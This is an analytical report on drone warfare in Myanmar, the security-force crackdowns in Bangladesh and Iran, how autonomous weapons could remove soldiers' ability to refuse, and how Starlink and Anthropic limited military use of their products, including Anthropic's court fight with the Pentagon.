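The rebels could in theory have escaped the jamming by switching to fibre-optic drones, but accounts differ on whether they did. Narang (2025) writes that resistance groups adopted them, whereas Arnold finds no such shift even in 2025. A few groups may have tried fibre-optic drones, but the drones did not spread as they did in Ukraine.

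### Counting the strikes

ACLED has the most detailed count of drone attacks by each side, but it covers only some of them. If several drones hit one place on one day, ACLED records a single event, and if drones strike during a battle, it records only the battle. Operation 1027 involved many battles, so most of its 20,000 bombs probably do not appear in the drone figures.

Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* gives a more recent count from a different dataset.

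| Dataset and period | Resistance | Army | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED, to May 2025 | More than 2,100 events | More than 570 events | Leaves out strikes during battles |
| Myanmar Peace Monitor, 1 January to 25 February 2026 | 12 events, all by PDFs | 40 events | Credits no strikes to the ethnic armies |

The resistance's lead of almost four to one in the older data becomes an army lead of more than three to one in the newer data. Part of this change may come from the switch between datasets. But ACLED had already found that the army was closing the gap quickly from late 2024 while resistance strikes declined, so the shift toward the army is fairly certain even if the ratios are not.

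The battle rule may also inflate the civilian share of deaths from army drones. At least 158 of the 191 people whose deaths ACLED attributes to army drone strikes were civilians (83%), but the total leaves out fighters whom drones killed in battle. The civilian count is still a minimum, and drones account for only a small part of the army's attacks on civilians.

ZMINA's *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific* gives a larger total, 4,700 drone strikes since 2021. The article doesn't explain what counts as a strike or who carried them out, so the number cannot be compared with ACLED's.

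### Territory and politics in late 2026

The army has retaken 22 of the 101 towns it had lost since the coup, according to *MAF’s Offensives Expand into FDI Territories* (2026) by the research institute ISP-Myanmar. It recaptured four in 2024, ten in 2025 and eight in the first half of 2026.

By retaking those 22 towns, the army regained only 24,124 square kilometres, or 8.86% of the area it had lost. That implies it had lost about 272,000 square kilometres and had yet to recover 248,000, roughly 37% of the country. Its gains follow roads and trade routes, which matter for moving troops and weapons, and extend less into the surrounding countryside. DVB's *Military sends convoy to Mogok as clashes persist one year after handover* (2026) describes continued fighting around Mogok, a ruby-mining town that the TNLA had given up under a ceasefire.

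ABC News' *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition* (2026) relays state media reports that in November 2026 the army captured 11 bases in the south in six days, including a regional headquarters of the National Unity Government. Journalists could not verify the claim, but nobody had challenged it. Two weeks later the Kachin Independence Army took an outpost in northern Shan State and cut an army supply route from Mandalay, according to DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State* (2026).

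The army has done worst in Rakhine, where the Arakan Army controls nearly the whole state and runs its own government. The army launched an all-out counteroffensive around the beginning of September but had made little headway by 4 December, according to Myanmar Now's *Three months into its all-out counteroffensive, the Myanmar junta makes little headway* (2026). The army kept bombing rebel-held towns from the air. Militarnyi's *Myanmar Military Strikes Rebel-Held Areas, Killing 49 and Injuring More Than 90* (2026) reports one series of strikes in late November.

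The army had more success in politics. Around the turn of 2026 it held elections in the areas it controlled, and coup leader Min Aung Hlaing became president in April. Many other countries condemned the vote. In late 2024 the army had judged that it could safely hold elections in only 161 of the 330 townships, according to the Stimson Center's *Too Little, Too Late*.

The army also controls the big cities much more firmly. ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military’s new leadership* (2026) describes AI-enabled cameras connected to identity and biometric records, which help police find dissidents. The army says it detained more than 20,000 people for online posts between 2024 and May 2026. The uprising has held out mainly in places where the state cannot station enough people to use such tools.

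The uprising has survived, but the war had killed at least 80,000 people by mid-2025 and driven more than 3.5 million from their homes. By mid-2026 arson had destroyed over 125,000 houses, mostly in areas the army was raiding.

### Why the army recovered

Drones are the most novel explanation for the army's recovery, but other things changed at about the same time. Conscription began in February 2024, bulk drone purchases in mid-2024, and China's open support for the army that August. The army retook 18 of its 22 towns in 2025 and 2026, after all three changes, so the dates alone don't show how much each contributed.

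Air power is a strong candidate explanation for the army's recapture of towns. The army carried out 1,134 air strikes between January and May 2025, compared with 640 in the same months of 2024 and 197 in 2023. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *The Junta’s Campaign to Recapture Resistance-Controlled Towns* counts 3,163 air strike events in 177 townships up to May 2026, of which 639 hit 15 townships that the army later retook. That is an average of about 43 events in each of those townships, compared with 16 in each of the others. Heavy bombing came before recapture, but this doesn't prove that it caused the recapture, because the army would also bomb hardest wherever it planned to attack on the ground.

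The military's jets became more accurate before the army had many small drones. Dave Eubank of the aid group Free Burma Rangers told AFP that air strikes missed by 500 to 1,000 metres in 2021 but by only 10 to 20 metres in 2023 (*Myanmar military adopts anti-junta fighters' drone tactics*, 2025). Yet the army suffered its worst defeat in late 2023, so accurate bombing was not enough without more strikes and fresh infantry.

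Conscription supplied the infantry for the army's 2025 offensives, which used more than 70,000 new conscripts. ACLED judged in mid-2025 that they still did not make up for the army's losses, and many of them served unwillingly. But retaking a town requires infantry, and without conscripts the army would have had far fewer soldiers to send.

**Chinese pressure** gave the army its easiest victories. Under a ceasefire that China brokered, the MNDAA withdrew from Lashio in April 2025 and escorted the army's troops into the town. Lashio, a garrison city, had been the most important capture of Operation 1027. The TNLA agreed to its own ceasefire in October and gave up Mogok and Mongmit. ISP-Myanmar attributes only these three of the 22 towns to mediation, but each ceasefire also freed soldiers to fight elsewhere. The return of Lashio also opened a road for attacks on other towns, according to ACLED's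 *Ahead of elections, Myanmar’s military capitalizes on foreign support*.

**Divisions in the resistance** made that pressure more effective. After taking most of their home areas, the ethnic armies made no major push into the centre of the country, where the PDFs needed help, partly because of China and partly because they had achieved their own aims.

The army used reconnaissance drones to guide its jets and artillery. In Bhamo, a northern town where rebels had trapped a garrison, army drones with night vision greatly slowed the attackers. Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026) reports that the army turned to FPV drones near the Thai border after it lost many infantrymen and Thailand complained about stray shells. That account comes from resistance officials, but it fits an army that is short of soldiers and wants to risk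 fewer of them.

Rakhine is the best comparison. The army has the same jets, drones and conscripts there as in Shan State, but the Arakan Army has not signed a ceasefire, and the army is not advancing. If drones were the main cause of the army's recovery, the army should have done better in Rakhine. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Arakan Army is one of the strongest rebel forces and has learned to jam drones. In September 2026 it was bringing down the large drones that carried food and ammunition to a besieged air defence base, according to Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*.

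Air strikes and Chinese pressure were probably the main reasons the army regained territory, though both probably needed conscription to have that effect. Drones probably mattered less. The army probably gained more from jammers and border controls, which took away much of the rebels' only air power, than from using drones itself. It would probably have retaken Lashio, Mogok and Mongmit without any small drones of its own, but the other 19 towns would have been harder to retake.

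### Do cheap drones favour rebels or states?

One view is that cheap drones help rebels because they let people without an air force attack from the air. Another is that drones help whichever side has industry, money and foreign suppliers, because that side can buy more of them and jam its opponent's. Different periods of the conflict in Myanmar lend some support to each view.

From 2021 to mid-2023, the evidence suggests that drones helped the rebels more than the army. New groups with almost no guns built drone units within a year, and the army had little defence against them. It is less clear that the uprising would have failed without drones, since it had wide public support and the army was spread thin.

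The offensives of late 2023 and 2024 were the high point for rebel drones, but they also support the other view more than they first seem to, because the groups that gained most already had officers, territory, income and access to Chinese sellers. They resembled small states more than citizens with a few drones. Madison similarly thought a militia needed local governments and chosen officers as well as arms.

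The evidence suggests that the state had the advantage from late 2024 through 2025. *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar* concludes that resistance groups were falling behind and that the army had gained the upper hand with Russian and Chinese technology. The briefing adds that the resistance's decentralized drone units encouraged inventiveness but fragmented its command. Small workshops can try many ideas, but none can equip a whole front with a new model when the old one stops working.

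In 2026 the state has more drones, better jammers and powerful backers, but it still cannot retake most of the territory it lost. Arnold argues that drones cannot substitute for the soldiers the army would need to recapture and hold so much land. Rebels can also still attack its air bases and helicopters. Six FPV drones attacked the Tada-U air base near Mandalay in September and forced a temporary halt to some domestic flights, according to Radio Free Asia's Burmese service (2026). The army has lost road access to many of its garrisons and supplies them by helicopter, so rebels wait to attack the helicopters when they land. *Myanmar’s resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone*, a post on the blog The Midgard OSINT Review (2026), lists six helicopters that rebels have reportedly damaged or destroyed since 2021, but rates the individual claims as low confidence.

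On balance, the second view explains more of the war. Suppliers and money decided which side led in drones, though that lead did not determine who controlled the countryside. Automated guidance could change that by making jamming less effective. It would presumably help the army first, because China and Russia can supply the army with new models in bulk. But guidance modules are cheap enough that the rebels could soon get them too, if traders could still bring them across the border.

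The army evidently thinks the border still matters. On 29 November 2026 Min Aung Hlaing met Thailand's prime minister in Hanoi and asked him to stop the smuggling of drones into Myanmar, according to Radio Free Asia. In August his army chief had pressed Thai officials about arms smuggling. The two countries' border is more than 2,400 kilometres long, and much of it runs through areas where the army is still fighting the groups that buy the drones.

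## Bangladesh in 2024 and Iran in 2026: when soldiers fire on crowds and when they refuse

Myanmar's army fired on protesters in 2021, and the survivors took up arms. In Bangladesh three years later, a movement with hardly any guns brought down the government in five weeks, largely because soldiers would not shoot. In Iran in January 2026, security forces killed thousands of people within days, and the government survived. The governments of Bangladesh and Iran both killed people with rifles and shotguns, so they depended on people willing to fire, and autonomous weapons might remove that dependence.

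### Bangladesh: orders the army did not carry out

Sheikh Hasina had been prime minister for 15 years when, in June 2024, a court restored a rule that reserved 30% of public jobs for descendants of fighters in the war of independence. Students protested, and in mid-July armed supporters of her party, the Awami League, attacked them on campus. The most detailed account of what followed is *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025), for which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) interviewed more than 230 victims and witnesses, as well as 36 officials and politicians, many of whom had served under Hasina.

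On the evening of 18 July the government cut off the internet and ordered the paramilitary Border Guard to use "maximum force". The next day, according to one senior official, Hasina told a meeting to arrest the protest leaders, kill them and hide their bodies. Border guards, police and the paramilitary Rapid Action Battalion fired on crowds across Dhaka, the capital, but could not end the protests. That night she imposed a curfew and sent in 27,000 soldiers.

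At first the army helped the police. On 20 and 21 July the police and the Rapid Action Battalion shot their way along the blocked highway to Chattogram, the main port, while soldiers followed to protect them from counterattack. A police commander complained to the home minister that when his men shot one person, "the rest do not budge."

The soldiers themselves rarely shot at people, though OHCHR documented three occasions when they did so deliberately. Serving officers testified that many junior and mid-level colleagues had been reluctant from the start. One commander told his officers to shoot only at "miscreants", a word vague enough to let them hold their fire. At a large meeting on 3 August, several officers told the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, that they did not want to shoot at fellow Bangladeshis.

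The protesters planned to march on central Dhaka on 5 August. Late on 4 August, the army chief and other commanders assured Hasina they could hold the city. The army and the Border Guard would block the roads into the centre, by force if necessary, while the police dealt with crowds.

Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal (2024) give a different account of that night in *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate*. Two serving officers told them the army chief had met his generals and decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. An Indian official said the army chief then told Hasina's office that his soldiers could not carry out the lockdown. OHCHR's sources say he told Hasina only late the next morning that the army could not keep protesters from her residence. The generals may have met after he left Hasina, or he may have reassured her while already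 planning to hold his troops back.

The army and the Border Guard mostly let the marchers through. One official said that 10,000 to 15,000 people an hour passed entry points that the Border Guard was supposed to control. The police kept shooting, and close to 400 people died that day, more than on any other day. At about 2 p.m. a military helicopter flew Hasina out of Dhaka.

OHCHR estimates that as many as 1,400 people died between 15 July and 5 August. The health ministry recorded 841 deaths, but some hospitals were overwhelmed and many families buried relatives quickly for fear of reprisals. OHCHR combined the ministry's list with others and removed duplicates, but it did not check every death, so 1,400 is an upper estimate. In a sample of 130 deaths that forensic doctors in Dhaka examined, military rifles caused 66% and shotguns loaded with metal pellets 12%.

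If the estimate is right, more than a quarter of the deaths came on the last day, after the army had largely stepped aside. The army's refusal brought down the government but did not stop the police from killing. The violence went both ways, and police reported that 44 officers died between 1 July and 15 August, according to UN Geneva's *Bangladesh protests probe reveals top leaders led brutal repression* (2025).

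Drones had a supporting role in the crackdown in Bangladesh. According to Prothom Alo's *Sheikh Hasina ordered use of drones, helicopter, lethal weapons to kill*, a Bangladeshi tribunal found that Hasina had ordered the security forces to locate protesters with drones, and that the forces then killed them using helicopters and lethal weapons. The tribunal convicted her in her absence in November 2025. The evidence included recordings in which she appeared to order lethal force, but Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh Hasina found guilty of crimes against humanity* (2025) questions the fairness of the trial. The Rapid Action Battalion admitted firing 738 tear-gas shells from helicopters but denied firing guns from them, and OHCHR could not determine whether it had.

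### Iran: which forces fired

Iran's protests began on 28 December 2025, after the currency collapsed, and soon reached all 31 provinces. Security forces had killed at least 28 protesters and bystanders by 3 January, according to Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (2026). That day the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, said the authorities should put "rioters" in their place.

The worst killing began on the evening of 8 January. Millions of people were in the streets when the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines, according to the UN's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* on Iran (2026). The next day Iran's National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to end the protests "without any restraint".

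The mission names four groups that deployed that night: special police units, the Revolutionary Guards, the Basij (a volunteer militia under the Guards) and plainclothes agents. Witnesses in Tehran and two nearby cities saw security forces fire shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns at crowds. In the northern city of Rasht, protesters fled from gunfire into the bazaar, which then caught fire. According to The Jerusalem Post, witnesses said officers on motorcycles and masked Basij shot people as they ran out. The commander of the special police said his men had used no firearms, but videos and the victims' wounds show that someone used them.

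The mission's account of the shooting mentions no unit that refused. Some men may have stayed at home or aimed to miss, and the blackout would have helped to hide it, but any refusals were too few to slow the killing.

The mission doesn't report armed drones either. Iran had earlier used technology mainly to watch people. Global Issues' *Iran protests* (2025) describes online and app-based repression after the 2022 protests. UN investigators reported that the authorities flew drones to look for women without headscarves. Such tools are most useful after a protest, when police want to know who was there. By mid-February 2026 the authorities had arrested more than 50,000 people, according to a human rights organization the mission considers credible. Some methods were simpler, such as arresting the wounded in hospital.

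### How many people died in Iran

Estimates of the death toll in Iran differ by more than a factor of ten. ICTJ's *At Least 3,117 People Killed During Iran Protests, State Media Reports* (2026) gives the government's total and an early count by HRANA, a human rights news agency based in the United States. The encyclopedia article *2025–2026 Iranian protests* gives HRANA's later count and the highest press estimates. Iran Human Rights published its own count in *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions* (2026).

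| Source | Deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government, 21 January | 3,117 | Everyone killed, including security forces |
| Iran Human Rights, January | At least 3,428 | Protesters in 15 provinces |
| HRANA, 21 January | 4,519 | Everyone killed, including 197 security personnel |
| HRANA, 5 February | 7,015 | Everyone killed, including at least 6,508 protesters; 11,744 more cases under review |
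| Press reports citing health officials | 30,000–36,500 | Protesters killed on 8 and 9 January alone |

Iran Human Rights counts only deaths that it has verified directly or through two independent sources, with hospital or morgue documents, so its figure is a minimum. The government's total is doubtful because, according to one witness, security forces made families say that their dead relatives had belonged to the Basij militia. Protesters would then be counted as defenders of the state.

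The highest estimates rest on health officials whom the reports do not name. HRANA's own files suggest some caution about them. On 30 January, Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Unreported Atrocities* (2026) gave 6,479 confirmed deaths and 17,091 under review. If those numbers came from HRANA, as seems likely, the backlog shrank by 5,347 cases over the next six days while confirmed deaths rose by only 536. Most of the cases that left the backlog were presumably duplicates or impossible to confirm. Even if every remaining case proved genuine, the total would be 18,759:

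**7,015 + 11,744 = 18,759**

A toll of 30,000 would therefore require more than 11,000 deaths that HRANA had not listed. That is possible in a country under a communications blackout, where reporting a death is dangerous, but a figure between 7,000 and 19,000 has better support. The UN mission found in September that killings had taken place "on a massive scale in all provinces" and that at least 221 of the dead were children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

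### The war that followed

The government was back in control by 19 January, but protests restarted in western Iran on 16 February and at universities on 21 February, according to doc.surf's *2026 Iran massacres*. A week later the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei in air strikes.

Nobody can know whether the second wave of protests would have grown, or whether the same men would have fired again. The crackdown worked for the 40 days between 19 January and the first air strikes, but the war has made it almost impossible to tell whether it would have worked for years. The war may have weakened the government by killing its leaders, but it also made it easier to treat protesters as enemy agents. In March the UN mission warned that repression was likely to get worse, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN Fact-Finding Mission Warns Iran’s Human Rights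 Crisis Could Worsen* (2026). By September Iran had executed at least 29 men in connection with the protests.

### Why loyalty differed

Ideology is the most obvious difference. Iran's revolutionaries created the Guards in 1979 to protect the new system from enemies at home as well as abroad, partly because they distrusted the regular army they had inherited. The Guards select recruits who believe in the system, and most people who join the Basij know they may have to use force against crowds.

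Hasina's government also selected for loyalty, but less thoroughly. Intelligence agencies checked the party ties of candidates for mid-level and higher police posts and of the candidates' relatives. Hasina personally approved senior police appointments. In the army, party politics mattered mostly at the top, and the officers who spoke up on 3 August were junior. The police, whom the government had vetted more closely, kept firing on protesters until her government fell.

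The Border Guard doesn't fit this explanation. It shot at crowds in July and stood aside on 5 August, under the same commanders. Many of them were army officers on secondment, as in the Rapid Action Battalion. The change probably came from expectations rather than beliefs, which don't usually shift in two weeks. By August it was much less certain that Hasina would still be in power to protect anyone who fired for her.

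Fear of punishment can lead soldiers to fire or to refuse, since they may face a court martial if they refuse and a trial if they fire and the government falls. Iran's commanders had more to fear from a new government, because the UN mission had already found that the authorities committed crimes against humanity in suppressing the 2022 protests. Bangladesh's police were in a similar position after years of unpunished killings. The Bangladeshi army had much less to answer for. It also had a safe way out, which its chief took by announcing Hasina's departure himself and promising an interim government.

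Financial incentives reinforced this difference. Bangladeshi soldiers serve in UN peacekeeping missions, which are prestigious and pay well by local standards. During the protests, the UN reminded the authorities that it excludes people involved in abuses from these missions, which reportedly made officers more reluctant to order their men to shoot. The Guards had no such income to lose, and the value of their business empire at home depends on the government's survival.

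Finally, Iran's rulers had enough separate armed forces to attack the crowds without relying on the regular army. Hasina had paramilitaries and armed party members too, but she needed the army once hundreds of thousands of people marched on the capital. Two countries are too few to rank these causes, but the Border Guard's change of behaviour suggests that armed men's expectations about what will happen next can matter as much as their beliefs.

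### Chenoweth and Stephan's comparison

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Each had at least 1,000 participants. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its full aim within a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. By their count, 53% of mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones.

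Their main explanation is that nonviolent campaigns were larger, with about 150,000 more active participants on average than violent ones, because people can join without weapons, training or a willingness to kill. A large and varied crowd is more likely to include soldiers' relatives and neighbours, and less likely to make soldiers fear for their lives. Both make soldiers more likely to defect. Campaigns that won over part of the security forces succeeded much more often.

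Chenoweth later proposed a rule of thumb that hardly any government survives a campaign that, at its peak, involves 3.5% of the population. The outcomes in Bangladesh and Iran fit this rule poorly and match defection more closely than crowd size. In Bangladesh 3.5% would be about 6 million people, many times the number who marched on Dhaka. In Iran it would be about 3 million, and if "millions" is accurate, the protests approached or passed that number.

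Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% had succeeded since 2010, down from 65% in the 1990s. Violent campaigns succeeded even less often, about 8% of the time. Chenoweth thinks that governments have learned to divide movements and keep their own forces loyal, and that movements now draw fewer people at their peak and rely too much on street marches organized online.

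Critics object most often to the label "nonviolent". The dataset sorts campaigns by their main method, so a movement whose members burn police stations can still count as nonviolent. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018) that riots tended to accompany political liberalization in 103 non-democracies. Alexei Anisin reclassified the campaigns in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) and concluded that strictly peaceful ones had no clear advantage over those with unarmed violence. Bangladesh would be hard to classify because its student leaders called for peaceful marches while crowds elsewhere beat policemen to death.

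Violent campaigns may also start with worse odds, because people may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest has already failed, as in Myanmar. Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for differences such as the type of government, but no dataset records how ruthless a ruler would have been against a different opponent. Defection, too, may be a symptom of a ruler's fall as well as a cause, since soldiers often abandon rulers who are already losing. In Bangladesh it was probably both. Hasina was weak by 4 August, but she still had a plan that might have worked if the army had carried it out.

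These objections weaken the claim that peaceful methods are twice as effective. They weaken the finding about defection less, because both riots and peaceful marches need soldiers to stop shooting.

### A weapon that cannot refuse

On 5 August 2024 Hasina had no force willing to block the roads into central Dhaka. Relatives in the crowd, hopes of a peacekeeping post and doubts about who will govern next week can make soldiers hold fire, but they would not have stopped autonomous weapons. Such weapons on those roads could have killed far more than 400 people and might have kept her in power, at least for a time.

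Whether autonomous weapons could have helped Hasina depends on who controlled them. They would normally belong to the army, and a general who would not order his men to shoot could also have left the machines switched off. Hasina would have needed them under her own office or a loyal unit, with software that put her orders above the chain of command, a property known as singular loyalty. She would also have needed the cooperation of the people who fuelled, armed and repaired them, though there would be far fewer of these than the 27,000 soldiers she sent into the streets. Shooting protesters would not have got the country working again, and business leaders were already complaining to her about the internet shutdown in July.

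Autonomous weapons would have changed little in Iran in January 2026, because the Guards, the police and the Basij were willing to fire and had more than enough guns. Such weapons might matter more later, if the war leaves Iran's rulers unable to pay their men or if those men begin to expect a new government. They might also reduce the number of gunmen the state has to reward with jobs and businesses. But a ruler with loyal troops does not need them. They would be most useful to a ruler in Hasina's position, whose army refuses to fire on crowds even though the police will.

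## Starlink and Anthropic: how much control a private supplier keeps

A ruler who replaced unwilling soldiers with machines would depend more on the companies that supply and run them. Two American companies have already tested how far a supplier can limit an army's use of its product. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, runs the Starlink satellite network, which Ukraine's army relies on. SpaceX reportedly cut off Ukrainian troops during an offensive in 2022 and went on to win more military business. Anthropic makes the Claude AI models, which the Pentagon began using in 2024. In 2026 Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its models, and the Pentagon excluded them from its supply chain.

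### The shutdown near Kherson

In September 2022, Ukrainian forces were advancing in the southern region of Kherson and hoped to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav. Musk told a senior engineer in California to cut Starlink coverage in the area, three people familiar with the order told Reuters (Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025)). Engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to Brovko's summary for the Ukrainian outlet Babel. Drones and artillery lost their links and the encirclement failed, although Ukraine later retook Beryslav. Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* attributes the order to his fear of nuclear escalation.

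SpaceX disputed the report's accuracy, and Musk had written a few months earlier that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine. The witnesses are anonymous, but three of them agree on the order, so he probably gave it, though his motive is less certain.

A separate dispute concerns Crimea. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) first said that Musk had switched off coverage near the Crimean coast to stop Ukrainian drone boats from attacking the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused a request to activate it, and Isaacson accepted the correction. The attack failed in both accounts, but the Kherson case differs from the corrected one because the army there lost a service it was already using.

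In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for Starlink service in Ukraine under contract. SpaceX also introduced Starshield, a military version, which Isaacson describes as a way to let the US government decide how armed forces could use it. The Pentagon has since spent billions of dollars on the two services and bought some satellites of its own, but Starshield still uses the Starlink constellation as its backbone, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). The new contracts formally moved decisions from Musk to Washington but gave Ukraine no control.

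### Cutting off Russia's terminals

SpaceX never officially sold Starlink in Russia. Russian troops used terminals that traders had imported through other countries and registered to front men, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At first the troops used the terminals for internet access and to relay drone video. By the end of 2025 they were fitting terminals to drones that could hit targets up to 80 kilometres behind the front.

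SpaceX and Ukraine had been slow to act, probably because Ukraine's forces had many more unverified terminals than Russia's, according to Meduza (2026). An indiscriminate block would have hurt Ukraine more than Russia.

Four days after a Russian drone hit a train on 27 January 2026, SpaceX imposed a speed limit that cut the connection to fast-moving drones but not to a terminal in a trench. From 5 February, a whitelist allowed only terminals that Ukraine had verified to connect. DroneXL (2026) counts 11 days from the train attack to the shutdown, though its own dates give nine. A similar effort with the Pentagon in 2024 had taken months.

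Besides grounding drones, the block disrupted communications between Russian units, which relied on Starlink for much of their frontline communication. Commanders had used it to watch live video and direct individual soldiers. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged soon afterwards that the block was reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines.

An armed movement that ran its drones over Starlink would be in Russia's position rather than Ukraine's. It could smuggle in terminals but could not get them onto a government's approved list, and it might lose the whole network in little more than a week.

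SpaceX still does not always know who is using Starlink. Schaller's *The coming Starlink reckoning* cites a November 2026 Washington Post report that Iran had used Starlink to attack American troops. Musk denied the report and demanded a retraction.

### The speed limit turned on Ukraine

Ukrainian drones avoided the January 2026 speed limit because they had access to Starshield. But on 14 October, according to Ukraine's military command, Starshield terminals began losing their connection above 160 kilometres an hour. The threshold then fell to 60–80 kilometres an hour before rising again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026).

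The cap roughly halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones, according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026). A drone that took about 38 minutes to reach a target 200 kilometres away at 320 kilometres an hour would take 75 minutes at 160, giving a convoy time to leave and air defences more time to shoot. The cap also left interceptor drones too slow to catch Russia's jet-powered Shaheds. President Volodymyr Zelensky blamed it for successful attacks on electrical substations. One of his commanders, Andrii Biletskyi, said in October that the effect on military operations had been brief and that civilians suffered more.

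Who gave the order is still in dispute. Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters that it came from inside the White House, which was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk ordered it. Musk said the US government controls Starshield, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that anyone at the White House had ordered a slowdown. President Trump said, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon" (Mollman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s influence over military operations faces renewed Republican scrutiny*).

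The two press accounts are compatible. Reuters' sources said Pentagon leaders had received a message that the service needed to be slowed, but did not say who slowed it. The White House could have asked for the slowdown and Musk could have told his engineers to make it. The officials' denials are harder to reconcile with each other, since someone must have changed the settings.

Musk also accused Ukraine of breaking civilian Starlink's rules by using it for offensive strikes, and said SpaceX had closed that "loophole". He described the service as limited to "civilian or defensive use", although its published terms also exclude defensive weapons (Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*). Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, replied that ordinary Starlink cuts out at as little as 70 kilometres an hour over Ukraine, too slow for strikes beyond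 the immediate front (Cook (2026), in *Zelensky adviser slams Musk over claims Ukraine violated Starlink terms*). Both men could be partly right, because a slow bomber such as the Nemesis might stay under that limit.

Zelensky said on 24 October that the services were back to the speeds Ukraine needed, but on 12 November he reported new restrictions. SpaceX said his report of new restrictions was false. In mid-November two soldiers told Cook that the cap was still in place, and on 6 December Congress was still asking who had imposed it.

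### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law did not yet account for AI's ability to assemble scattered data about citizens.

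President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later his department ordered Claude removed within 180 days and barred defence contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. Croxton (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label is more typically applied to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

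Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. In March it was on track for almost $20 billion in annual revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*, so the Pentagon's full $200 million, even if paid in one year, would have been about 1% of that. A ban that extends to other contractors threatens more of the company's revenue. Few Ukrainian drone makers could afford to refuse as Anthropic did.

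OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's refusal. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes", but said the contract also barred using its models for domestic mass surveillance or to independently direct autonomous weapons. The weapons clause applied only where law, regulation or department policy required human control, so a change in policy could loosen it. Musk's AI company, xAI, had reportedly already accepted the "all lawful" standard. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

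### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the first designation | |
| 8 April | | Three judges decline to suspend the second while the case continues |
| Late August | The court rules the first designation unlawful | |
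| 25 September | | The panel upholds the second, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the San Francisco court called the first designation "illegal and baseless" and "unlawful retaliation". The Washington panel applied a different law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchases. Its majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. The second ruling did not overturn the first because they concern different designations, but one valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

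Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported a rehearing, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026).

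On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had appeared by early December, so the exclusion remained in force.

### Who should decide

The government argues that the president and Congress should decide how the armed forces fight, rather than company executives, because voters elect them. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government. The Pentagon also says it does not intend to use Claude for either forbidden purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

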